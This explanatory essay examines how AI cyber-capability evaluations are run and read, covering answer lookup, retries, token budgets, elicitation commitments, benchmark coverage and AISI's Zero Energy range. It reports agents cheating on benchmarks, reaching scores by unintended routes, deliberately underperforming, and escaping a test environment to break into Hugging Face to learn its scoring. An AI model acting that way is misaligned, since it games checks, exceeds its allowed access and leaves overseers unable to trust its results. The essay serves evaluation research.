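Some agents with internet access have looked up benchmark answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software they needed. Some used it to find fixes that the projects had since published. Others found published answers to capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench. Because the agent finds the answer during the test, this can happen even with a flaw that became public after the model's training ended.

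Looking up answers made little difference to the scores in CAISI's records, which cover models from 2025 and earlier. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents succeeded this way in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. They warn that models that are better at solving problems may find new ways to cheat. Disconnecting the network does not remove answers left inside the test environment, such as those in SEC-bench's version histories.

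Such restrictions make scores comparable. If one model can search the web and another can't, the gap between their scores may reflect web access rather than skill. Restrictions also strengthen a lower bound, because an agent that repairs a flaw without the internet could presumably repair it with the internet too.

Limits on lookups, tools and time don't help establish an upper bound on capability. An attacker can read documentation, study published patches and install any useful tool, without a one-hour time limit. Looking up an answer spoils a test of skill, but it doesn't make an attack any less damaging. A sealed environment can also hide skills that need a connection. EviRepair had no advantage on a class of web flaws that let an attacker trick a server into contacting other machines, and its developers suspect this is because their agents could not reproduce such flaws offline.

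Typical repair tests often make the task easier than a real attack by giving the agent a PoC or a description that an attacker would lack, but they also make it harder by removing internet access, which an attacker would have. Nobody has measured how much these differences offset each other, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Testers who want to know how dangerous a model could be sometimes remove the restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this, and its *Incident Report* describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. These conditions are much better for ruling out a dangerous capability, but they make scores harder to compare, and testers have to watch for answers the model looked up.

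Scores also depend on whether the model's safeguards let it attempt the task. OpenAI describes Critical capability as what a model can do "with the right tools and access". The exploit-writing results it published for Astra came from Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives selected defenders fuller access than ordinary customers get. CWE-bench counts a refusal by the model's provider as a failed repair, much as CyberBench does. That is fair when measuring how useful a product is to its customers, but a low score caused by safeguards would not be reassuring if an attacker stole the model or found a way round them.

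### Checking how an agent got its score

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, they apparently did so mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Someone has to check how the agents obtained a score in such a run before it can count as a measure of the skill being tested.

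Models often try to cheat. In one AISI analysis, every model tried to cheat on some of the cyber tests. Most attempts may fail, since failed attempts far outnumbered successful ones in CAISI's older records.

Successes that don't use the intended flaw can still be common enough to affect a decision. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which tests exploitation, agents got credit in at least 4.8% of runs by producing the required effect some other way. An extra 4.8 percentage points would lift an agent with a true score of 46% over a 50% trigger. Undetected cheating also undermines the use of a success rate as a lower bound on capability.

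Hamin and Edelman recommend that testers read the transcripts, the records of everything an agent did during a test, using AI tools to help with the volume. They also want testers to close loopholes and give agents clear rules, and they want each benchmark to have a common standard for what agents may use.

A developer that hopes to rule out a danger has just as much reason to read transcripts of failures. Some will show an agent that could not find the flaw. Others may show a refusal, a blocked connection, or an agent that nearly finished the repair and stopped without testing it. These last three are not evidence that the model lacks the skill.

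## Effort: attempts, computing budget and elicitation

An agent can also fail a task because it had too few attempts, too little time or too small a computing budget. Testers set these limits, so every score partly reflects how much they allowed. They can also prepare the model before the test by writing better instructions, training it not to refuse, or fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the work). More effort usually raises the same model's score, but the gain ranges from almost nothing to several times the original score.

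### One attempt or twenty

Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@20 counts a task as solved even if 19 of the 20 attempts fail.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task each time it tries, and no attempt affects any other. It fails a single attempt 95% of the time. The chance of failing all 20 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one success. For a chance p per attempt, the formula is:

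pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If every task in a benchmark were like this, the agent would score 5% with one attempt per task and about 64% with 20. Fourteen attempts would take it past a 50% trigger.

Real attempts are not independent, because the model has the same knowledge and blind spots each time. Another agent might always solve the same 5 tasks out of 100 and never solve the other 95. Its pass@1 would also be 5%, and its pass@20 would still be 5%. Real agents fall between these extremes, and nobody can tell where from pass@1 alone.

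The makers of *CWE-bench* gave eleven agents four attempts at each of its 250 tasks. These are the results for three of them:

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 132 | 66 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 138 | 44 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 92 | 92 | 66 |

Astra's success rate rose only from 64.2% on pass@1 to 72.8% on pass@4, because it solved most tasks either every time or never. If it had had an independent 64.2% chance on every attempt at every task, its pass@4 would have been about 98%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was much less consistent, so retries helped it more, and its pass@4 was slightly higher than Astra's. Six of the eleven agents would have reached a 50% trigger on pass@1, and all eleven would have on pass@4.

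Retries can also be cheap. An attempt by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 4 cents on average, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. Four DeepSeek attempts therefore cost less than a tenth as much as one Opus attempt, and they were more likely to include a correct repair.

However, somebody has to recognise the correct repair. The benchmark's marking program does this with tests hidden from the agent, but a defender with four different patches for a new flaw has no such program. Attackers can recognise success more easily because, as *CWE-bench* points out, a working exploit is itself the proof. Pass@k therefore describes an attacker better than a defender, at least if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the software, since repeated failures against a live network may set off an alarm.

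Feedback on whether an answer is right can also help a model find the right one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit up to 999 answers per task and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, resubmitting raised scores by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. The difference was smaller probably because a model can run its own code to check whether it works.

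### The Institute's time horizons

Testers often limit effort with a token budget, which usually covers everything the model reads and writes during an attempt, including its reasoning. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word.

The UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures what it calls cyber time horizons, using a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model can complete with a given chance of success, set here at 80%. The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

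AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resembled the ones in the test. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded that trend.

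The 80% level is stricter than many attackers would need. A model with a 50% chance of completing a longer task would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 87.5% of the time, but the task would still lie beyond the model's 80% horizon.

AISI says it uses the cap to keep results comparable over time and the horizon measurable. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert only 12 hours. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

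AISI chose the cap partly to keep scores down, and says that it "understates what frontier models can do". That is reasonable for the sake of a consistent trend line, but it makes the capped horizon unsuitable as an upper bound for ruling out dangerous capability.

### What larger budgets showed

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8% of the tasks fell only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. (That example was an illustration, not a measurement.)

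AISI's *More compute, more capability* later recalculated the time horizons. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure exceeds the length of the suite's longest task, at 12 hours, so it is probably partly extrapolated. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

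A cap on tokens affects long tasks most. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week's work. An agent with 2.5 million tokens may have plenty for short tasks but run out on long ones, which are more like a real attack. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

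An attacker could afford these budgets. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Testers pay more in total because they need many tasks and several attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's capture-the-flag suite would cost about $3,550 per model, which is very little for a company deciding whether its newest model is dangerous.

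### When more effort stops helping

Extra effort sometimes raises success rates only slightly. Shen and colleagues reran three of the PatchBench agents with a limit of $25 per task, five times the original $5, and recorded their patches at every $5 of spending. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 59.2% at $5 to 61.5% at $15, then stayed there. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 56.8% to 58.2%, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash from 44.1% to 46.4%. They conclude that the agents were not limited mainly by budget.

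They are probably right about money, but few of the original runs were limited by it. Codex used up its $5 on only 6.6% of the tasks, and the other two agents used up theirs on 8.9% and 5.6%. In the remaining runs, where a larger budget would have made no difference, the agent stopped by itself, often with a patch that blocked the original crash but did not fix the flaw.

Of PatchBench's 213 tasks, 146 (69%) were solved by at least one of the 11 agents. The other 67 were solved by none, though only three agents ever had the larger budget. Pooling the agents' results therefore added about nine points to the best single score, while five times the budget added about two. Running 11 agents uses more compute than running one, but the comparison suggests that the plateau had as much to do with how each agent worked as with how hard the tasks were.

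McFadyen and colleagues found a similar plateau on SWE-Bench Pro. Their result is more convincing because their software prompted the model to refine its answer or try something different after each submission. Raising the usual maximum budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. When models failed, they had nearly always begun to repeat themselves, and few had run out of tokens. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on this benchmark and another programming benchmark when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, so most of the benefit seems to come at smaller budgets.

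Attack scores are more likely than defensive scores to keep rising as the computing budget grows. All ten models that AISI tested on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench's capture-the-flag challenges but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive work. A developer who sees a defensive score level off therefore cannot assume that attack skill has levelled off too.

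Larger token budgets do not always help on the attack side either. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an anonymous "Model E" ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget made almost no difference. Model E may have been an older model. According to AISI, many models before November 2025 levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes.

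### When a plateau supports an upper bound

A plateau shows that one way of adding effort has stopped working. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget for a single run from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and the average score rose by 0.3 points. When they split the 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. A tester who had tried only longer runs would have concluded that the models had reached their limit.

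On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, ten separate attempts raised the success rate only from 67.3% to 70.1%. Longer runs also gained little, and the two results together are better evidence of a real limit than either alone. But both come from one simple harness. EviRepair raised GLM-5.2's score on SEC-bench from 62% to 94% by organising the work differently, and even a much larger budget in the original harness might not have revealed that capability.

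Feedback can also raise success rates. On CyberGym-E2E, where more time had been bringing smaller and smaller gains, Shi and colleagues gave two agents a summary of their failed attempts and some targeted advice, then let them start again. Success rates rose by 5 to 7 percentage points.

The point at which success rates plateau also depends on the model, so a developer who keeps the time limit that suited its last model may underestimate the next one. In *ExploitGym*, where agents turn known flaws into working attacks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within half an hour and had only 16 after six hours. A two-hour limit seems generous for that model, but Mythos Preview went from 127 successes at two hours to 204 at six and was still improving. The main results list 157 successes for Mythos Preview with a two-hour limit, so its two-hour figure is uncertain.

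A plateau best supports an upper bound when the agents kept trying until they ran out of ideas, the testers spent more than the attacker could, and scores level off at about the same point with longer runs, separate attempts, feedback and other harnesses. None of these studies meets all of those conditions. A developer could at least roughly meet them for people misusing its model, because human attackers have limited money and know roughly the same techniques as the testers. The bound would then apply to that model on those tasks, and would need rechecking whenever someone found a better technique or tokens became much cheaper.

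AISI is working on a more modest tool, which it calls a "minimum informative budget". Evaluators would keep raising the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks, and would treat scores from smaller budgets as incomplete. They could then at least tell whether a model scored low because it is weak or because the test ended too early.

A best-of-many score with a large budget gives a higher lower bound on capability than a low-effort score does, but it isn't an upper bound, because someone with a larger budget or a better method may exceed it. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model built for security work, is therefore too generous when it calls the high-effort scores that others publish "legitimate upper bounds for risk governance".

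### What frameworks promise about elicitation

Seven of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 include a commitment on elicitation. These commitments use different standards to judge elicitation effort.

Under OpenAI's framework, testers try to approximate everything that the assumed adversary could extract from the model, using the highest-capability settings, the best available harnesses and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, the framework treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". This is the most accurate description of what testing can achieve, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that lets OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group conclude from low test scores that a model is neither High nor Critical. The group must decide how far above the lower bound the model's real capability might be, and METR quotes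 no rule for doing so.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, since revised, Anthropic could rule out a dangerous capability only by showing that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, even with enough resources to estimate what a realistic attacker could do. The researchers had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its safeguards, and therefore test it without safety training. They also had to consider what an attacker might gain from better harnesses, expert instructions and fine-tuning. Microsoft similarly scales its effort to the resources of the attackers it is worried about.

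This standard is appropriate because a rule-out only has to cover the people who might misuse the model, but it depends on who counts as a realistic attacker. A state intelligence service would justify a much larger budget than a teenager with a $20 subscription, so a company that assumes the attacker is a teenager will find it much easier to rule out dangerous capability.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must carry out "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that minimise the risk of failing to bring out the model's full capabilities. These include fine-tuning the model or adjusting its computing budget, harness and tools. An outsider can compare a company's methods with the best published ones, which makes this standard easier to check than one based on an imagined attacker. The standard also becomes stricter as methods improve. Its weakness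 is that the whole field may be using computing budgets that are too small, as AISI's results suggest was common until recently.

Google DeepMind promises less, seeking to equip its models with "appropriate scaffolding" (a suitable harness) so that the results are more likely to reflect the systems people will build with them. Amazon promises the most, with "maximal capability evaluations" that determine the "outer bounds" of dangerous capabilities. If "outer bounds" means true upper bounds, no test can establish them.

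None of the clauses METR quotes gives a number of attempts, tokens or dollars. Meta's newer framework does require ten attempts at each simple hacking challenge, but a company could keep most of the other promises with almost any budget it was willing to call realistic or appropriate.

### How an outsider could check

The simplest improvement would be for developers to publish the limits they used. AISI asks testers to report token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time limits, and says that some organisations do so, but inconsistently. According to *CT0*, published high-effort scores are impossible to reconstruct because they leave out the budget per task, the harness and the number of samples.

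Outsiders could learn more from a graph of success against spending than from a single score, because they could see whether performance was still rising when the test stopped. They would also need to know why the failed runs ended. Shen and colleagues report how often each agent exhausted its budget, and *ExploitGym* reports that GPT-5.5 hit the two-hour limit on 36% of its tasks. A developer who published a low score alongside a timeout rate like that would struggle to present the score as the most the model can do.

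*CWE-bench* goes furthest in disclosing its attempts. It provides the records of all 4,400 attempts on its 100 public tasks, with the final patches, grading logs, token counts and costs, and a script that recalculates the scores. Anyone can use the records to check whether an agent gave up early or refused. Developers could not safely release such records for their most serious attack tests, since they might contain working exploits.

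For those tests, outsiders must rely on reviewers with private access. OpenAI says that if it decides a model warrants deeper testing, it will work with independent evaluators "when available and feasible". Anthropic's version 2.2 promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had fine-tuned a model before testing it without judging how well the fine-tuning was done. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but this doesn't show how much effort went into the testing.

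Reviewers also have to consider that a model might underperform deliberately, which AISI has found that models can sometimes do when prompted.

The most direct way to check a developer's elicitation is to try to beat its score. If an outside team gets a much better result from the same model on the same tasks, the developer's elicitation was inadequate. If the team fails, the elicitation may still have been inadequate, because both may have missed the same method. Outsiders can usually try this only after the model's release, and unless they have special access, the public version's safeguards may prevent the test.

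## Coverage: what the tasks leave out

A developer learns from a benchmark only how the model does on the benchmark's own tasks, however much effort goes into the test. The developer wants to know how the model would do on all the flaws and systems an attacker might target, which is a far larger set. A score can be a poor guide to that larger set because the benchmark has too few tasks or the wrong kind.

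### How much chance is in a score

Suppose an agent completes 10 of 20 tasks drawn at random from a very large pool. Its success rate on the whole pool is probably near 50%, but the 20 tasks may have been unusually easy or hard for it. A 95% confidence interval is a range of rates produced by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of such draws. Here it runs from about 27% to 73%, so a developer with a 50% trigger can't tell whether the agent's true rate is above or below it.

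More tasks narrow the interval, but slowly. With 100 successes in 200 tasks, it is still about 43% to 57%. Anthropic's checkpoint for Claude Opus 4.5 used 45 tasks, and a single run with 21 successes out of 45 has an interval of about 32% to 62%. Anthropic averaged ten runs, which reduces the error from chance variation between attempts but not the error from which 45 tasks were in the set.

An agent that fails all 40 tasks may still have a true success rate above zero. If its rate is p, it fails all 40 with probability (1 − p)^40, which is 5% when p is about 7%. At any higher rate, it would fail all 40 less than 5% of the time, so about 7% is the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate.

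A limit of 7% may not be low enough to rule out a dangerous capability. An agent with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 40 tasks about two times in three. If an attacker used it on 100 similar targets and the results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 63%.

Benchmark tasks are not a random sample of what matters, though all these figures depend on that assumption. Drawing a random sample would require a list of everything an attacker might try, and nobody has one. Benchmark makers instead choose flaws that they can find, recreate in a container and grade with a program. The interval accounts for chance but not for those choices. A thousand more tasks of the same kind would narrow it to a few percentage points without covering anything the benchmark now leaves out.

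Even two sets of tasks from the same makers can give different rankings. *CWE-bench* has 100 public tasks and 150 private ones. Gemini 4 Argon came first on the public set with 67.8% and fourth on the private set with 63.2%.

### The gaps in repair benchmarks

*CWE-bench* also compares repair benchmarks by how many kinds of weakness they cover, using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. It also checks them against the OWASP Top 10, a list of ten broad categories of web application risk.

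| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | Kinds of weakness | OWASP categories | Where the flaws come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | 2 | Not reported | 1 | Bugs that OSS-Fuzz found |
| PatchBench | 213 | 2 | 16 | 1 | Past flaws moved into newer code |
| PatchEval | 230 | 3 | 39 | 7 | Public CVE records |
| LiveCVEBench | 190 | 14 | 74 | 9 | Public CVE records |
| SecProbe | 353 | 6 | 151 | At least 5 | Planted in AI-written projects |
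| CWE-bench | 250 | 8 | 185 | 10 | Planted in real projects |

CyberGym-E2E is the benchmark with the most tasks and one of the narrowest. A score on its 920 tasks has a sampling margin of only about three points either way, but all of the tasks involve bugs that one Google service found in C and C++ programs. Benchmark makers often use memory errors like these because a sanitizer can detect them.

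The OWASP column is a little unfair to PatchBench and CyberGym-E2E because the OWASP list leaves out most memory errors, which can be among the most serious flaws when they occur in a browser or an operating system. A benchmark made up entirely of memory errors is narrow but not trivial.

CWE-bench, the broadest of the six, includes only 183 of the catalogue's 956 active entries, or 19%. But the catalogue also lists hardware faults and bad habits such as missing documentation, which nobody can exploit directly. Of the entries that suit this kind of test, CWE-bench includes 26%, ranging from 16% for access control to 50% for injection flaws (where a program treats an outsider's data as commands). It has 250 tasks for 185 kinds of weakness, so most kinds have a single task, and one success is weak evidence of how a model would handle another flaw of that kind.

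The mix of tasks can decide whether a model sets off a trigger. If CWE-bench had contained only C and C++ programs, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 75.0% instead of 67.1%, which is enough to set off a 70% trigger. GPT-6 Astra repaired 79.5% of the flaws in cryptography and the handling of secrets, while no agent averaged more than 59.8% on authentication. Each of these groups has only 17 to 40 tasks, though, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

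### Flaws that nobody has found yet

Most repair benchmarks use flaws that people have already found and fixed. Planted flaws are new to the model, but their designers made sure that each one could be exploited and that a test could detect it. Attackers would most want the flaws that experts have missed despite years of searching, and these may be much harder to find.

ExploitBench is an attack benchmark built from past flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on the original version and 39.0% on one rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have seen the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the original score was a bad guide to how the model would do on recent flaws.

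Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code that the best models hadn't already saturated, so it used real-world records instead. Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their software. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

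This looks like strong evidence of a leap in skill, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Field data like this does cover new flaws, but it doesn't separate a model's skill from how much people spent on using it.

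### One success can be enough

An average weights every task equally, but an attacker doesn't have to. Two agents could both score 30% if one had a 30% chance on every task and the other repaired every memory error and nothing else. If repair skill carries over to attack at all, the second agent is the bigger worry for anyone who runs software written in C, because an attacker can use it only on the programs it is good at.

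A developer can also lower its model's average score, without making the model less dangerous, by adding tasks the model can't do. *CWE-bench* recommends reporting results for each class of weakness, and a developer could go further by basing its trigger on the model's score in its best class. That would cause more false alarms, since the best of ten small classes will often have a high score by luck.

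Not every success matters, of course. Crashing an obscure image converter is a long way from taking over a hospital's network, so the difficulty and importance of the successes count for more than their number. Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, sorts its results by difficulty. Its FrontierCyber suite asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

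| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

One Elite success would probably be more informative to a developer than another ten points on the Easy challenges, but it would barely change the overall average. A score of zero on the Elite challenges is weak evidence of safety unless there are many such challenges. If there were ten, a model that solved none could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%. The difficulty labels are also only a rough guide, since Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

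### From puzzles to whole networks

In repair benchmarks, the agent works on one program in a container. A serious attack on an organisation usually involves many machines, and the attacker may move between them using a stolen password or a misconfigured permission, without exploiting a software flaw.

The UK's AISI built its cyber ranges to test this. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to plan an attack and carry out every step by itself. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute had been adapting public capture-the-flag challenges, which were too simple and unrealistic for the risks it had in mind and rarely included defenders watching for intruders.

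One of the early ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small company in 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 steps and never finished.

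Opus 4.6 had therefore completed exactly half the steps without ever finishing an attack, which would have been enough to set off a trigger at 50% of steps. A trigger at 50% of attempts would not have gone off even for a model that had finished three attacks. Counting steps looks better for a developer worried about missing a danger, because it shows that a model is getting close while its success rate is still zero.

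These are the published results for three of the institute's ranges, including a harder one called "Zero Energy":

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
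| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the two figures for the newer Mythos come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Three successes in ten runs give a confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the success rate, so Mythos Preview's lead of one success over GPT-5.5 is too small to show that it is more capable.

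The Last Ones has weak defences, no active defenders, and a route that its designers left open on purpose. The agent isn't penalised for setting off alarms. For these reasons, AISI said in April that it couldn't be sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, the institute published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range where some of those excuses no longer apply. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate systems for the company's corporate, management and research computers, with single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated security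 software on individual machines. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The agent's goal was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429, and succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. An unrelated technical fault cut off its twelfth run.

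GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, even though it had the best repair score of the 11 agents tested on PatchBench. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. The gap between the two models had been smaller on easier tests. On CyScenarioBench, which also tests complete attacks, Irregular measured average success rates of 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra.

Twelve successes in 12 runs put the one-sided 95% lower limit on the success rate at about 78%, but only for Zero Energy's network, because every run was an attempt at the same task. That network is unusual because it is small and has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that most companies have. Thesis9 points out that this gives the attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

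Other limits mean the result overstates the danger to a well-run company. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was watching, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the network's settings also gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would. The runs are therefore good evidence of what the models can do from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they could get one.

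The institute also warned that its results were a lower bound on capability. Thesis9 reports that the institute thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical, but Sol's failures don't show that it can't do the tasks.

### When the test runs out

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, as writing that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The success rate is already saturated for the two Astra models, so only time and cost still distinguish them.

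A model with a perfect benchmark score may be barely able to do the hardest task, or it may be far more capable than the test requires. Like any other score, a perfect score is a lower bound on capability, but it gives no upper bound because the model didn't fail any of the tasks.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100% because some tasks are faulty or impossible. Epoch AI treats the maximum as 95% for CyberGym, where some task descriptions are too vague, and as 65% for ExploitGym, where many of the vulnerabilities can't be turned into the kind of attack the test requires. With a ceiling of 65%, a model must complete more than three-quarters of the achievable tasks to reach a 50% trigger. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze. If the same ceiling applied to that run, Astra completed about two-thirds of the achievable tasks and was still below a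 50% trigger.

Saturation can also hide a jump in capability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked about equally good in early comparisons, partly because both scored near the top of the benchmarks then in use, and partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI later combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The estimate for Mythos Preview is imprecise, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, but the old benchmarks could hardly have shown a lead of any size.

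In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing frontier models, while existing tests were losing their value. It quoted a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months". David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "useless".

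Slater's company sells AI-run security testing. It used extra training and human expertise to get its results, so an ordinary model in an ordinary harness would not have done as well. Harder public benchmarks such as ExploitGym have also appeared since late 2025. A saturated benchmark still gives a lower bound on capability and can identify weaker models, though it can't measure how capable the strongest ones are. The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026), a follow-up to the Axios story, therefore overstates the problem when it says that the tools for measuring danger "have stopped working".

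Slater's other complaint is harder to answer. He told Axios that testers were measuring only the "bare bones fundamentals" and were a long way from knowing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Zero Energy partly addressed this five months later, but no one was defending the network.

### Would a varied set of tests be enough?

But nobody has to rely on one benchmark. The institute uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty as well as its ranges. Puzzles test one skill at a time, ranges test whether a model can chain skills together, and searches of real software test whether it can find something new. Low scores on all of them, with a good harness and a large budget, would be much better evidence that a model isn't dangerous than a low repair score, because any danger that remained would have to be of a kind that none of them tested.

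Coverage depends largely on whether the tests measure different things. Epoch AI's 15 or so benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws, and only one is explicitly about defence. None of the institute's published results come from a network that people were actively defending. The Zero Energy tests also did not measure how much a model could help a human attacker, as Zorz notes. Many safety frameworks define their thresholds by that kind of help.

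A test built to fill a gap in coverage may also fail to fill it. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. When Mythos Preview failed it in April, it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI could conclude little about its skill with industrial systems. Counting that failure as a low score for industrial attacks would have been a mistake, and a newer version of the model passed the test a month later.

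Adding tests also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a developer acts whenever any one of ten tests reaches its trigger, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model will set off at least one of them about 40% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Averaging the ten results would avoid this, but nine ordinary scores could again hide one dangerous skill.

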